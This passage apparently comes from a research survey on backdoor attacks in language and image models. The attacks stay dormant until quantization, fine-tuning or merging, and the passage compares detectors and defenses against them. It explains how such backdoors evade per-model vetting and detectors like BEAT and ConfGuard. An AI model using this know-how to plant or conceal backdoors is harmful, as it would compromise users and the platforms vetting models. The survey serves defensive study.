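Quantization and random noise, which take little compute, activated the brand-name attack more reliably than fine-tuning did. Quantizing the attacked Llama model to 4 bits made the brand name appear in 91.8% of its answers, and adding enough random noise raised the rate to 99.1%. As with SMOKE, the harmless version of the model seems to occupy only a small region of weight space. Fine-tuning also moves the weights out of that region, but it trains the model to give normal answers at the same time.

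A tester could therefore look for FAB without fine-tuning anything. FAB normally trains with noise, but versions trained without it responded to noise in the same way, so the test does not depend on that part of the training. The tests do have to be strong enough, because the rate stayed below 1% with 8-bit quantization or a small amount of noise. An attacker who expected these tests could also train the model to behave well under them, and nobody appears to have measured how much that would weaken the attack.

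### What must the attacker know about the fine-tune?

Papers on fine-tuning attacks disagree about whether the attacker must know something about the user's data. FAB requires no such knowledge. *Dormant Backdoor* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also reports an attack that needs no knowledge of the user's task. The attack simulates fine-tuning on substitute data and optimizes the model and a trigger together. The paper reports that ordinary fine-tuning then strengthens the backdoor on a variety of datasets. It criticizes earlier attacks of this kind for assuming access to the distribution of the user's data.

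Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026), in *Poison-then-Hide*, acknowledge that their attacker must anticipate what the user will do. They target image encoders, networks that turn pictures into numbers for later tasks such as classification. The attacker has to guess the type of task and one of its classes, then collect a small set of similar images. For example, to attack a pneumonia-detection model, the attacker might use public chest X-rays.

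The attack has three stages:

- The attacker fine-tunes several copies of a clean encoder and designs a trigger that works on all of them.
- The attacker trains the encoder on the expected task and the backdoor together.
- The attacker suppresses the backdoor with further training and publishes the encoder.

In one test, the model sorted aerial photographs into 45 classes, and the attacker wanted it to label triggered images as parking lots. The attack's success rate was 0.01% before the user's fine-tuning and 87.1% after it. However, before fine-tuning, the published encoder identified the correct class only 2.1% of the time, about the same as guessing. A tester who had only that encoder therefore had no working aerial photograph classifier to check for the backdoor.

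The attack can work even if the attacker's images come from a different dataset than the user's. With a ResNet-50 encoder, it succeeded on 94.1% of triggered images when the user fine-tuned on another collection of aerial photographs. But it can fail if the attacker wrongly guesses what kind of images the user has. An attack prepared for photographs of house numbers changed 45.2% of predictions to the attacker's digit when the user fine-tuned on house numbers too, but only 0.04% when the user fine-tuned on handwritten digits, even though the ten classes were the same.

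These requirements differ largely because the attacks aim at different harms. Advertising and dangerous answers can appear in almost any language model, whatever the user trains it for. An attacker can target a particular wrong label only if the user's classifier has that label, so the attacker has to know something about the task. *Dormant Backdoor* appears to be an exception, but its claim needs testing on tasks as different as house numbers and handwriting.

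Jin and colleagues also compared their attack with FAB, which they adapted to images. On the aerial photographs, FAB's backdoor was active in 97.3% of triggered images before fine-tuning and only 22.4% afterwards. FAB therefore does not transfer easily to image encoders, but this result is weak evidence about how it performs on language models, which it was designed for.

Six of the seven defenses in the study either failed to remove the backdoor reliably or had unacceptable drawbacks. One of these, MIMIC, retrains the suspect encoder with help from a clean one. It reduced the attack's success rate to below 4%, but further fine-tuning on clean data raised it again, in one case to 47%. A defense that seems to have removed a backdoor may therefore only have made it dormant. The seventh defense, CLIP-Inspector, works only on CLIP, a family of models that connect images with text. It detected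 all five attacked CLIP models and reduced the success rate to 2.2%, with 95.1% accuracy on clean images.

Fine-tuning attacks, like merging attacks, can steal data. Gloaguen and colleagues cite *Be Careful When Fine-Tuning on Open-Source LLMs* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025), in which an attacker prepares a model to reveal the data a user later fine-tunes it on. The attacker needs access to the fine-tuned model.

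### Pruning and low-rank compression

Pruning makes a model smaller by deleting weights, often those closest to zero. Suppose one weight of 1 produces a harmful behavior and 20 weights of −0.05 cancel it. Deleting every weight smaller than 0.1 in size removes the 20 canceling weights and leaves the harmful one. TIES similarly discards the smallest shifts in each task vector before a merge, so it could also remove small shifts that were canceling a harmful behavior.

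Low-rank compression replaces a weight matrix with a simpler one that keeps its strongest patterns and drops the weakest. Evans and Tanner (2026), in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, cite work from 2021 in which pruning or quantization activated hidden behavior, and report that low-rank compression can do so reliably as well. They also prove a limit on such attacks. Suppose a classifier's score for the correct class is higher than the next-best score by γ, and L limits how fast the scores can change as the weights change. Then any change Δ to the weights that alters the prediction must satisfy

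‖Δ‖ ≥ γ / (√2 L)

where ‖Δ‖ is the length of the change. For γ = 3 and L = 10, a change shorter than about 0.21 cannot alter the prediction.

The limit applies to any change in the weights, including a merge, but it would be hard to use as a safety check. Moving each of a million weights by 0.005 gives a change of length 5, far above 0.21. A defender would also have to calculate the limit separately for each input, and couldn't do so for triggered inputs without knowing the trigger.

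### Distillation

Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. Gloaguen and colleagues tested what happens when a user downloads an attacked model and trains it as the student of a clean teacher. The brand name then appeared in an average of 6.7% to 17.0% of answers, although the rate on mathematics varied widely between runs. Learning from a trustworthy teacher therefore does not necessarily make a student safe. These results leave open whether a malicious teacher could pass dormant behavior to a clean student.

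### Which steps can a tester repeat?

The table compares the activation steps from the points of view of an attacker and a vetter (someone who tests an upload before others use it).

| Activation step | Who performs it | What the attacker must predict | Versions of the step | Can a vetter reproduce it? | Trigger needed in the input? | Best reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization | the user, or someone who publishes a smaller copy | the type of rounding and the precision | a short list of common methods | yes, exactly for most methods | in the image backdoors, but not the language-model attacks | 0.4% to 100% of triggered images misclassified |
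| Pruning or low-rank compression | the user, or someone who publishes a smaller copy | roughly how much the user will remove | a few methods, at many strengths | yes, for each strength tried | depends on the attack | hidden backdoors activated, with the original accuracy preserved |
| Fine-tuning | the user, often on private data | little for FAB; the type of task and a class for Poison-then-Hide | unlimited | only through sample runs | not for FAB, but yes for the other two | 3.1% to 94.7% of dangerous requests answered |
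| Distillation | the user | that the user will train the attacked model as the student | unlimited | only through sample runs | no | brand name in 17.0% of answers |
| One-sided merge (SMOKE) | the user | the base model, and a large enough coefficient | grows with every honest model | only through sample merges | yes | 0% to 95.8% of triggered dangerous requests answered |
| Multi-sided merge | the user | that the user will choose all the attacker's models | grows with every upload | only with the matching models | for MergeBackdoor, but not TrojanMerge or Colluding LoRA | chance level to nearly 100% of triggered inputs misclassified |

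The attacks had different tasks, so the rates in the last column can't be used to rank them. Even on a single task, the rate depends on what researchers count as success. Jin and colleagues tested an older attack on a classifier that decides whether tissue contains a tumor. By the usual measure, it succeeded on 57.0% of triggered images, because the attacker's label was already correct for many of them or would have been predicted without the trigger. Among images for which the other label was correct, the trigger changed the prediction to the attacker's label in only 1.9%.

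Quantization is the easiest step to test in advance because the result usually depends only on the uploaded weights and the method. If users mostly choose among five methods at three precisions, a vetter can make and test all 15 quantized copies. The vetter must still detect the harm, which is easier for advertisements or needless refusals than for a backdoor with an unknown trigger. If a method rounds randomly or adjusts the rounding to the user's data, users' copies may also differ from the ones the vetter tested.

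A vetter can test only a sample of the possible fine-tunes, because users have their own data and settings. If a quarter of plausible fine-tunes activate an attack, five independent trial runs would miss it 24% of the time, and ten would miss it 6% of the time. Each trial requires a training run, although noise and 4-bit quantization are substitutes that take less compute and work against FAB.

Sample merges can likewise expose SMOKE. To reach more users with one upload, an attacker must give the malicious behavior more ways to activate, which makes a vetter more likely to find one. The same is true of quantization attacks that work across several methods and fine-tuning attacks that work on many datasets.

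Multi-sided merges largely avoid this trade-off, because an attacker can reach many users by promoting two matched models together, even though the harm appears only when each is merged with its particular partner. Testing a model with a few random partners would almost certainly miss the attack, as the mismatched LoRango pairs showed. A vetter has to know which models the user will combine, and the attacker may not have uploaded the second one yet.

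## Why does vetting each model separately miss these attacks?

Anyone who tests models one at a time before merging them relies on an argument with three premises:

1. Each model passed its tests.
2. A model that passes its tests is safe when people use it alone.
3. A merge of models that are each safe alone is safe.

If all three are true, the merged model is safe. Better testing can strengthen the first two, but the third is false in general because the safe region is not convex.

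The attacks break different premises:

| Attack | What fails | Why |
|---|---|---|
| BadMerging, Merge Hijacking | passing the tests means the model is safe alone | the backdoor is already active, but the tests don't include its trigger |
| PhiMM | passing the tests means the model is safe alone | the upload obeys an instruction that the tests don't include |
| TrojanMerge | each model passed its tests | three of the six altered models answer far more dangerous requests than the originals |
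| Merger-as-a-Stealer | depends on the meaning of "safe" | the victim's model refuses to reveal private data but still contains it |
| MergeBackdoor, SMOKE, Colluding LoRA, LoRango | a merge of safe models is safe | each model behaves normally, or nearly so, until someone combines it with others |

Checking each model more carefully is a sensible response to attacks like BadMerging, by Zhang and colleagues, whose backdoor is already active in the uploaded model. But even for ordinary backdoors, a clean scan is weaker evidence than detectors' published accuracy suggests. In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues point out that detectors do well on standard benchmarks, but it is unclear whether they reliably find backdoors in the wild. They investigated this by varying how they planted the backdoors. An attacker can do the same, and has no reason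 to follow the benchmarks' method.

The attack by Lu and colleagues is harder to classify because the answer depends on what counts as a safe model. The victim's model didn't reveal private data to people who queried it until the merge, so by that standard the merge made it unsafe. But if a safe model must not contain such data at all, the victim's model was never safe, and testing its answers could not have shown that it was.

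### What the detectors found

Wang and colleagues ran existing backdoor detectors on MergeBackdoor's constituent models and on the merged models. They report that "even the most knowledgeable detectors" failed to identify anomalies before the merge. In their conference slides, they say slightly more cautiously that existing methods fail to do this "effectively". Since the constituents ignore the trigger, a detector that examines behavior had almost nothing to find. In their reproduction supplement, the researchers recommend checking the merged model instead.

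For SMOKE, Chen and colleagues give results for two detectors, BEAT and ConfGuard.

BEAT uses a probe, a dangerous request that the model normally refuses. It attaches the probe to a suspicious input and measures how much the model's likely response changes. If the input contains a working trigger, the model should become much more likely to answer the probe, so BEAT gives the input a high anomaly score when the change is large.

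The researchers scored 100 dangerous requests with the trigger and 100 without it, then calculated the AUROC, another name for the AUC used in the membership tests. For graded scores like these, the AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen triggered input scores higher than a randomly chosen untriggered one. There are 10,000 such pairs here, so the merged Llama model's AUROC of 94.4% means that BEAT ranked about 9,440 of them correctly.

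ConfGuard monitors the probability a model assigns to each token it writes. A trigger often makes a backdoored model assign unusually high probabilities to the tokens in its answer, so ConfGuard flags responses that contain a run of very probable tokens. Chen and colleagues adapted it to look for harmful answers instead of a fixed string.

They report its results as an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged inputs that contained the trigger) and recall (the share of triggered inputs that the detector flagged):

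F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An F1 of zero means that ConfGuard flagged none of the triggered inputs.

| Model | BEAT, original | BEAT, malicious upload | BEAT, merged | ConfGuard, original | ConfGuard, malicious upload | ConfGuard, merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41.2% | 50.2% | 94.4% | 23.7% | 0% | 78.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 70.9% | 57.4% | 96.3% | 3.3% | 0% | 80.9% |
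| Qwen-3.5-9B | 74.6% | 51.1% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 87.4% |

Both detectors give much higher scores after the merge. BEAT's results for the uploaded models are close to chance, given the margin of error of about eight percentage points with 100 inputs of each kind.

BEAT partly separated the triggered inputs even in the original Gemma and Qwen models, which have no backdoor, probably because the trigger's odd wording slightly changes a normal model's response. SMOKE trains the uploaded model to refuse with or without the trigger, which may have removed that difference. On this measure, the malicious models look cleaner than the models they came from.

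ConfGuard's scores for the merged models are less impressive than they look. Chen and colleagues seem to have tested equal numbers of triggered and untriggered inputs, so a detector that flagged every input would have 50% precision and 100% recall, for an F1 of 66.7%. ConfGuard scored 78.3% on the Llama merge, which it could get by, for example, catching 90 of 120 triggered inputs and wrongly flagging 20 of the 120 untriggered ones. It clearly detects something after the merge, but it would miss some attacks and wrongly flag some other requests.

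ConfGuard scored zero on SMOKE's uploads, but it can find backdoors in other unmerged models. Chen and colleagues also tested a version of Merge Hijacking without the extra training meant to hide the attack. These uploaded models answered 90.8% of triggered requests, and ConfGuard detected them with an F1 of 87.5% for Llama and 82.8% for Gemma.

BEAT did worse than guessing on the same Merge Hijacking models, with AUROCs of 38.9% and 33.1%. It relies on a model refusing dangerous requests that lack the trigger, but these models answered about 60% of them. This failure would hardly matter in practice, because anyone who ran an ordinary refusal test would reject such a model immediately.

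### The detectors may have been right

SMOKE's uploaded models answered none of the 120 triggered requests in the main test, so they had no backdoor behavior for BEAT or ConfGuard to detect. Chen and colleagues describe these models as evading detection, but if a detector tests whether the uploaded model misbehaves, a negative result is correct, and a more sensitive detector of the same kind would also return one.

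A detector that examines weights does have something to find before the merge, because the attacker's preparation is already in the weights. PEFTGuard missed this preparation when it labeled the adapters in *Colluding LoRA* benign.

The tests also included the trigger in half of BEAT's inputs. A vetter who doesn't know the trigger has only untriggered inputs and can't calculate an AUROC, which requires triggered inputs to rank them against. Even the merged model could look clean to this vetter, because SMOKE's Qwen merges refused every dangerous request without the trigger. BEAT's perfect score on Qwen therefore depends entirely on having triggered inputs to examine.

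BEAT's results are better evidence for screening requests once the merged model is in use, when the attacker has to send the trigger. Even then, a detector with a high AUROC may raise too many false alarms to be practical. If one request in 10,000 contained the trigger, a detector that caught every such request but wrongly flagged 1% of the others would raise about 100 false alarms for each real attack. The untriggered inputs in the BEAT test were all dangerous requests, so the results don't show how often BEAT would flag ordinary ones.

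Chen and colleagues also did not test SMOKE against the detection methods they list for use before release, which include trigger inversion and weight perturbation. Their scenario involves a platform that vets models before release, but BEAT and ConfGuard both monitor inputs or outputs during use. Chen and colleagues note that the pre-release methods mostly target backdoors with a fixed output, such as one label, while SMOKE's harmful answers vary with the request.

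Trigger inversion searches for an input pattern that produces the attacker's output. It would probably find nothing in the uploaded model, where even the real trigger has no effect. Weight perturbation seems more promising, because SMOKE's backdoor can appear when the weights change.

The 8-bit copy of the malicious Llama model answered 91.7% of dangerous requests with the trigger and 72.5% without it. A platform that made this copy and tested it with dangerous requests would therefore see the failure without knowing the trigger. The paper has no figure for an 8-bit copy of the original Llama model, so rounding alone may account for some of the 72.5%. But the original answered only 8.3% at full precision, so rounding is unlikely to explain most of the difference.

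The same approach could fail on another model. After brief training on refusals, the malicious Qwen model answered 95.8% of triggered requests but still refused every untriggered one. A vetter who didn't know the trigger would have concluded that the extra training had done no harm.

So a platform might catch some one-sided attacks by testing each upload along with copies that have slightly altered weights. This is still per-model vetting. It is unclear whether it would expose one half of a matched pair, because the harm may need the particular change that the other half supplies.

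### Why not test every combination?

A platform could try to find matched pairs by testing uploads together, but the number of combinations grows quickly. With n adapters there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs and n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 triples.

| Adapters | Pairs | Triples |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4,950 | 161,700 |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 166,167,000 |
| 10,000 | 49,995,000 | 166,616,670,000 |

If a test takes one minute, a single machine could test 1,000 adapters individually in under 17 hours. Testing every pair would take 347 days, and every triple about 316 years, even if each set were merged in only one way. With four merging methods at five settings each, testing every pair would take 19 years.

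Testing a newly uploaded adapter alone might take a minute, but at that rate, testing it with each of the 10,000 already in a repository would take almost a week.

*Colluding LoRA* makes the same argument for 10,000 adapters, but counts every possible subset, which gives 2 to the power of 10,000. A platform needs to consider far fewer, because nobody loads thousands of adapters at once, and in Ding's experiments, splitting the attack among more than three adapters brought no real benefit. At one minute per test, a company with 1,000 machines could test all the pairs in about 35 days, which would be expensive but feasible. Testing all the triples would take the same machines more than 300 years.

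A platform can also skip many combinations. Adapters for different base models usually can't be combined, and people use few of the rest. Testing popular pairs first would cover most use in a service like Alibaba's, where few pairs recurred. But it would miss a malicious pair until enough people had adopted it.

A platform could also run fewer tests by loading several adapters together. Six adapters contain 15 pairs, so a platform with 1,000 adapters could cover every pair in as few as 33,300 tests, if it could arrange the groups so that no pair was repeated. LoRango's matched pairs usually still worked with four unrelated adapters present, which suggests that these tests could find them. Language models would be harder to test this way because harmless adapters can also weaken refusals, as Ding's coding adapter did, so testing six at once could cause many false alarms.

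Even if a platform happened to merge and test a matched MergeBackdoor pair, it would see a normal classifier unless its test inputs contained the trigger.

The number of possible model combinations is a problem for a platform that wants to certify uploads for everyone. But a person doing a merge has already chosen the models and needs to test only that combination.

### What do platforms check?

Many models may receive less vetting than the attack papers assume. *Colluding LoRA* describes platforms that inspect each adapter for harmful behavior, unusual weights and poor performance, and SMOKE's scenario includes a backdoor check. But people can run downloaded adapters without any such review.

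Chen and colleagues support their scenario by noting that platforms such as Hugging Face increasingly inspect models for security. They cite a scanner that Hugging Face offers through JFrog, a software security company. They don't explain what the scanner checks, and "security inspection" can mean two very different things.

One check searches the files for malicious code. Some formats, such as Python's pickle, can contain instructions that run when a user loads the model, and these could steal passwords or install other software. A scanner can look for such instructions without asking the model a question. Formats such as safetensors avoid this danger by storing the weights as plain data.

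A second kind of inspection tests what the model does or analyzes its weights for signs of a backdoor. Checking for merge-conditioned attacks requires this kind, because the attacks need no malicious code. A file containing one of SMOKE's models could correctly pass even a perfect code scan. A user who sees that a model has passed a security scan may then assume that someone has tested its behavior.

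An attacker has little reason to build a merge-conditioned attack against a platform that checks only for malicious code, since an ordinary backdoor would also pass. The extra effort makes more sense when the victim tests each model's behavior but doesn't repeat the tests after the merge. A company with a formal approval process may fit that description better than a public repository does.

### Has anyone done this outside a laboratory?

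The evidence for merge-conditioned attacks comes from researchers' experiments, not from known victims. Ding kept the colluding adapters out of public repositories. Wang and colleagues published their working MergeBackdoor models and code so that others could check the results, but they openly labeled the models as part of an attack study and did not trick anyone into merging them.

Incident reports would be a poor guide to how often these attacks happen. The platform's scan of each upload would find nothing wrong, and many merged models never leave the company that made them. The victim may never see the harmful behavior if it needs a trigger, and may otherwise mistake it for an accident, since merging can weaken refusals even without an attack.

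To confirm that a harmful merge of individually harmless models was an attack, an investigator would first have to repeat the merge with an unaltered model in place of the suspect one and check that the harm disappears. That would show which model caused the harm, but not that anyone intended it. A hidden trigger would be much stronger evidence of intent, because ordinary fine-tuning is unlikely to make a merged model refuse dangerous requests until a particular phrase appears. Attacks like TrojanMerge and Colluding LoRA have no trigger, so the investigator might have to rely on the size of the effect and on who supplied the models.

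## What can the person doing the merge check or change?

A person doing a merge has two advantages over a platform that vets uploads. They have the merged model, so they can test it, and they know exactly what went into it, so they can repeat the merge with something changed.

The simplest measure is to send the merged model ordinary dangerous requests before anyone uses it. This should expose attacks that have no trigger, such as TrojanMerge and Colluding LoRA, with only a few requests. The lowest rate of harmful answers from any of Ding's colluding pairs was 47.8%, and a model with that rate has about a two in a million chance of refusing 20 independent requests in a row. A larger test is still sensible because some merge settings weaken the attack without removing it. The tester should also send the same requests to the constituents and their base model, since some of these models answer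 dangerous requests even without an attack.

The test has to cover the specific harm of concern. A merged model that refuses to answer questions about weapons may still reveal a customer's address. An organization that contributed a model trained on private records can check for such leaks better than an outside inspector, because it knows what is in the records and can ask the merged model for them.

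A hidden trigger defeats this kind of test, and adding one barely weakens the attack. In the RogueMerge paper, Zhang and colleagues trained versions of three attacks (prompt injection, jailbreaking and system prompt extraction) that worked only when the prompt contained a particular word. The merged models' attack success rates were within 3.5 percentage points of a clean merge's when the word was absent, and within 4.3 points of the original attack's when it was present.

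A tester could look for a one-word trigger by adding each word from a list to a request that the model normally refuses. At one second per test, a list of 100,000 words would take about 28 hours, but testing every three-word phrase from the same list would take about 32 million years. No study covered here tried this search, and it would fail if the trigger were a made-up word or worked only in certain positions.

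Scanners that try to reconstruct the backdoor had trouble with RogueMerge. BAIT searches for the output the attacker wants, and it gave the true one a score of 0.38, below its alarm threshold of 0.85. GenLLMGuard's 20 best guesses at the trigger did not include the real one. BEAT and ConfGuard detected SMOKE's backdoor after merging, but they need inputs that contain the trigger.

### Repeating the merge with something changed

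If a merged model fails a test, the person doing the merge can find out which constituents are responsible by repeating the merge with a different one left out each time. With five constituents this takes five extra merges, whereas trying every combination of two or more would take 26. None of the attack studies tested this procedure, so the results in the table are predictions based on how the attacks work. They assume four constituents, A to D, and a test that can detect the harm.

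| Cause of the harm | Which reduced merges should be safe |
|---|---|
| A carries a one-sided attack | the one without A |
| A and B are a matched pair | the one without A and the one without B |
| A and B each carry a one-sided attack | none |
| A is an uncensored model | the one without A |
| Too many task vectors at full strength | possibly all four |

If leaving out models never produces a safe merge, the person doing the merge can instead start from one trusted model and add the others individually and in pairs.

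When a model is left out of a merge, the coefficients of the others should stay the same. Going from an average of four models to an average of three raises each remaining model's share from a quarter to a third. SMOKE's backdoor mostly disappeared in an average of four models but survived in an average of three, so removing a benign model could bring it back.

Removing the malicious model may not remove all of the harm. According to *Backdoor Vectors*, BadMerging's optimized triggers exploit weaknesses already in the base model, and they work even on merges made entirely of clean models. An ordinary patch trigger has no effect on such merges.

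The person doing the merge can also change it as a precaution when the tests found nothing. Replacing one of the models with a model for the same skill from an unrelated maker should break a matched pair, even if nobody learns the trigger. Merging the models in unequal proportions should also weaken TrojanMerge, though it may not remove all of the harm.

These changes are much less effective against an attack prepared for unknown partners. RogueMerge's jailbreaking success fell from 88% to 63.8% as the number of merged tasks grew to five, and swapping the honest partners barely changed it. Zhang and colleagues also merged their malicious task vector with fine-tunes of a different checkpoint, a version of Llama 3 with further pretraining. Backdoor success fell from 99.3% to 84.3%, while jailbreaking success stayed about the same. RogueMerge is a merge-surviving attack, but SMOKE's results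 with one and two partners suggest the same conclusion.

### Does merging with clean models cure a backdoor?

Merging a backdoored model with other models often weakens an ordinary backdoor, as *Here's a Free Lunch* found with text classifiers. *Backdoor Vectors* ran a more demanding test, merging one backdoored image classifier with nine clean ones for the same task, each with a coefficient of 0.1. It also strengthened each attack by combining several backdoors and keeping only the weight changes whose signs agreed in all of them.

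| Attack | Success after merging, CIFAR-100 | Success after merging, ImageNet100 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary patch backdoor | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary patch backdoor, strengthened | 12.2% | 29.5% |
| BadMerging | 27.3% | 84.0% |
| BadMerging, strengthened | 97.2% | 100.0% |

Clean models almost eliminated the ordinary backdoor and barely affected the strongest one, although both had the same small share of the merge.

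An attacker can prepare for interference from honest models by training with simulated merges. The SMOKE attack goes further, because merging with honest models, which is supposed to weaken the backdoor, activates it. Averaging in more models still dilutes SMOKE's backdoor, but it dilutes the useful specialists just as much. Giving a model a small share of the merge doesn't guarantee safety either, since BadMerging's backdoor survived at a coefficient of 0.1.

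### Merging methods designed for safety

Almost all tests of merging-specific defenses used backdoors that survive merging. The main exception is a safety-optimizing merge that Li and colleagues tried on TrojanMerge. It avoided the harm only by giving nearly all the weight to one model, so the result was close to that model alone. That model was one of the attacker's, with whatever damage the attack had done to its abilities.

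*Mitigating the Backdoor Effect for Multi-Task Model Merging via Safety-Aware Subspace* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) presents an early defense called defense-aware merging (DAM). DAM learns two masks that select weights to reset to their pretrained values. One selects weights where the tasks interfere with one another, and the other selects weights that seem to carry a backdoor. To identify the second group, DAM searches for small changes to images that mislead the merged model. This search needs sample images, but not labels or knowledge of the trigger.

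The researchers merged six image classifiers, two or four of which had backdoors, and compared DAM with the best ordinary merging method they had tried.

| Backdoored models | Method | Attack success on the affected tasks | Accuracy on all six tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | ordinary | 70.8% | 85.9% |
| 2 | DAM | 64.5% | 85.2% |
| 4 | ordinary | 44.5% | 86.6% |
| 4 | DAM | 34.0% | 85.9% |

Even separate clean models gave the attacker's label to 33.2% of triggered images on the two tasks and 22.4% on the four. Relative to that baseline, DAM removed about a sixth of the attack's effect on the two tasks and half on the four. DAM lowers accuracy only slightly, but the backdoor still works.

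Adding one clean model for each backdoored task helped more. With two backdoored models, the average attack success rate under DAM over the six tasks fell from 35.8% to 24.5%, about the level of separate clean models. The paper also claims that DAM defends against BadMerging, because adding that attack raised the success rate by only about one percentage point. But it gives no figure for the same attack without DAM, so the attack may have been weak in this setup.

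### Subtracting a backdoor

*Backdoor Vectors* proposes a defense called injection backdoor vector subtraction (IBVS). The defender plants a simple backdoor of their own, such as one triggered by a white square in the corner of an image, and works out how it changed the weights. They then subtract that change from the merged model, hoping that the attacker's unknown backdoor has a similar effect on the weights.

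In the paper's own tests, the better version of IBVS reduced BadMerging's success on ImageNet100 from 84.0% to 65.3% and lowered accuracy by 0.3 points. It barely reduced the success of the strengthened attack, which stayed above 99.8%.

Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameters to Feature Space*, tested IBVS independently and found a much higher cost. They also present their own defense, linear feature path minimization (LFPM). LFPM trains one more model to classify images correctly despite disturbances that resemble a trigger, and blends it into the finished merge. If τ is the merged task vector and τ* the task vector of the extra model, the new weights are

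W′ = W₀ + (1 − α)τ + ατ*

where α sets how strongly the defense acts. Training used 10,000 ordinary images and no examples of the real trigger.

The table compares attack success and average accuracy on six tasks. LoBAM is a version of the attack that uses LoRA. SAM and PAM are general training methods that look for weights that can change slightly with little effect on the model's behavior.

| Defense | BadMerging success | Accuracy | LoBAM success | Accuracy |
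|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 98.4% | 63.6% | 86.1% | 58.4% |
| IBVS | 64.2% | 42.9% | 8.6% | 38.8% |
| SAM | 10.0% | 40.6% | 3.2% | 53.7% |
| PAM | 4.4% | 46.7% | 3.1% | 52.2% |
| LFPM | 0.5% | 58.7% | 3.8% | 54.5% |

LFPM is clearly the best of these against BadMerging, and about as good as SAM and PAM against LoBAM. Under BadMerging, it lowered accuracy by an average of five points. The drop was at most three points on four tasks, but 16.5 on satellite images and 9.8 on traffic signs. Someone who was merging mainly for those two tasks might reasonably decide not to use it.

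Zhu and colleagues also tested LFPM against an attacker who knows about it and trains the backdoor to resemble normal features. LFPM still reduced the attack's success rate from nearly 100% to 2.4%. This is better evidence than most defenses in this field have, though the same team designed both the attack and the defense.

### Would LFPM work on a merge-conditioned attack?

LFPM relies on cross-task linearity, the approximation that when the weights of two fine-tunes of one base model are averaged, each layer's output is close to the average of that layer's outputs in the two models. If this held exactly for every input, MergeBackdoor would be impossible, because averaging two models that don't respond to a trigger would produce a model that doesn't respond to it either.

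Zhu and colleagues derive a limit on how far the approximation can fail. If δ is the distance between the two models' weights and M is the greatest curvature along the line between them (how sharply the output bends as the weights change), a merge with shares α and 1 − α can deviate by at most

α(1 − α)Mδ² / 2

The earlier two-weight network, whose output is the product of its weights, reaches this limit. The models (2, 0) and (0, 2) have δ² = 8 and M = 1, so an equal average can deviate by at most 1, and its actual deviation is 1. A merge-conditioned attack therefore needs constituent models that are far apart or separated by a strongly curved region.

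This doesn't rule out LFPM as a defense, because LFPM blends its extra model with the finished merge, where the backdoor is already active. It might work on a merged pair of MergeBackdoor image classifiers, but the paper doesn't test this. It also doesn't offer a version for language models that answer dangerous requests, where there is no fixed set of labels to train on.

### Can weights or internal responses reveal a dormant part?

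A defender can compare the constituent models' weights before merging. Zhang and colleagues measured the average cosine distance between each task vector and the others, where 0 means that two vectors point the same way and 1 means they are at right angles. RogueMerge's jailbreaking vector scored 0.9634, inside the benign range of 0.9625 to 0.9798. Grouping the vectors by similarity also failed to separate malicious from benign ones, because benign task vectors already differ so much from one another.

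A matched pair might be easier to find, since its two halves have to fit together. In TrojanMerge, the hidden changes are ΔW + R and ΔW − R. If R is three times as long as ΔW and at right angles to it, the changes point in nearly opposite directions, with a cosine distance of 1.8. Ordinary fine-tuning would make this pattern less clear in the full task vectors, but a distance well above 1 would still be unusual. Only someone who has both models can make this comparison. The check is an inference from the attack's equation, and an attacker could probably disguise the pattern once people looked for it.

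Other methods compare a model's internal responses with those of a trusted reference. LFPM's first stage does this by searching for a disturbance that strongly affects the merged model but leaves the relevant features of the original pretrained model alone. Like trigger inversion, this kind of search would have little to find in one of SMOKE's uploads, because the malicious behavior exists only after the merge.

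Cross-task linearity suggests another comparison, also untested. The merger could send the same dangerous requests to the merged model and its constituents, then check whether the merged model's internal activations are close to the average of the constituents' activations. This check should detect a TrojanMerge pair without any trigger, but an ordinary refusal test would too. The comparison would be useful only if it detected attacks too weak to show in the answers, and benign merges also deviate somewhat from the average. For MergeBackdoor and SMOKE, the inputs would still have to contain the trigger.

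### Repairing a model before or after the merge

Zhang and colleagues also tested four general repairs on RogueMerge. Norm clipping shrinks any task vector longer than a set limit. The other three are retraining the supplied model on clean instruction data, training it to imitate a smaller trusted model (distillation), and deleting the weights most involved in the attack (pruning). Each cell in the table gives the attack success rate, followed in brackets by the merged model's average ability, with the base model set at 100.

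| Condition | Backdoor | Prompt injection | Jailbreaking | System prompt extraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean merge | 0% (123) | 33–34% (123) | 3–18% (123) | 6–9% (123) |
| Attack, no defense | 99.3% (132) | 49.0% (133) | 69.8% (128) | 78.0% (129) |
| Clipping, limit 1.5 | 80.0% (130) | 45.3% (128) | 46.5% (117) | 67.7% (126) |
| Clipping, limit 1.0 | 40.5% (123) | 44.0% (128) | 40.3% (115) | 68.3% (126) |
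| Clipping, limit 0.5 | 0% (112) | 36.7% (121) | 29.5% (114) | 66.0% (112) |
| Fine-tuning | 98.3% (132) | 49.0% (134) | 58.3% (128) | 77.3% (128) |
| Distillation | 59.8% (130) | 45.0% (135) | 65.5% (126) | 74.0% (128) |
| Pruning | not tested | 45.0% | 63.0% | 37.3% |

The paper calls the loss of ability from clipping prohibitive, which seems too harsh. At a limit of 1.0, clipping cut the backdoor's success by more than half and left the merge as capable as a clean one. The strictest limit removed most of the increase in prompt injection and left the merge two points less capable than a clean one, yet the paper describes that attack as largely unaffected. The paper doesn't report how much ability clipping removes from a merge that nobody has attacked, which is the case most users would face.

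Pruning halved system prompt extraction with almost no loss of ability, but it required examples of the attack. Fine-tuning helped very little, except against jailbreaking.

None of these four tests involved a merge-conditioned attack, where repairing an upload can backfire. Chen and colleagues argue that platforms rarely repair the models they host, because the models are large and the original training data is missing, so whoever downloads a model has to repair it. But in their tests, rounding or retraining an upload sometimes activated SMOKE's backdoor and sometimes left it dormant but able to activate in a later merge. It is probably safer to merge first, then repair the result and test it again, because before the merge there is no visible misbehavior to show whether a repair has worked.

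### Who made the constituents?

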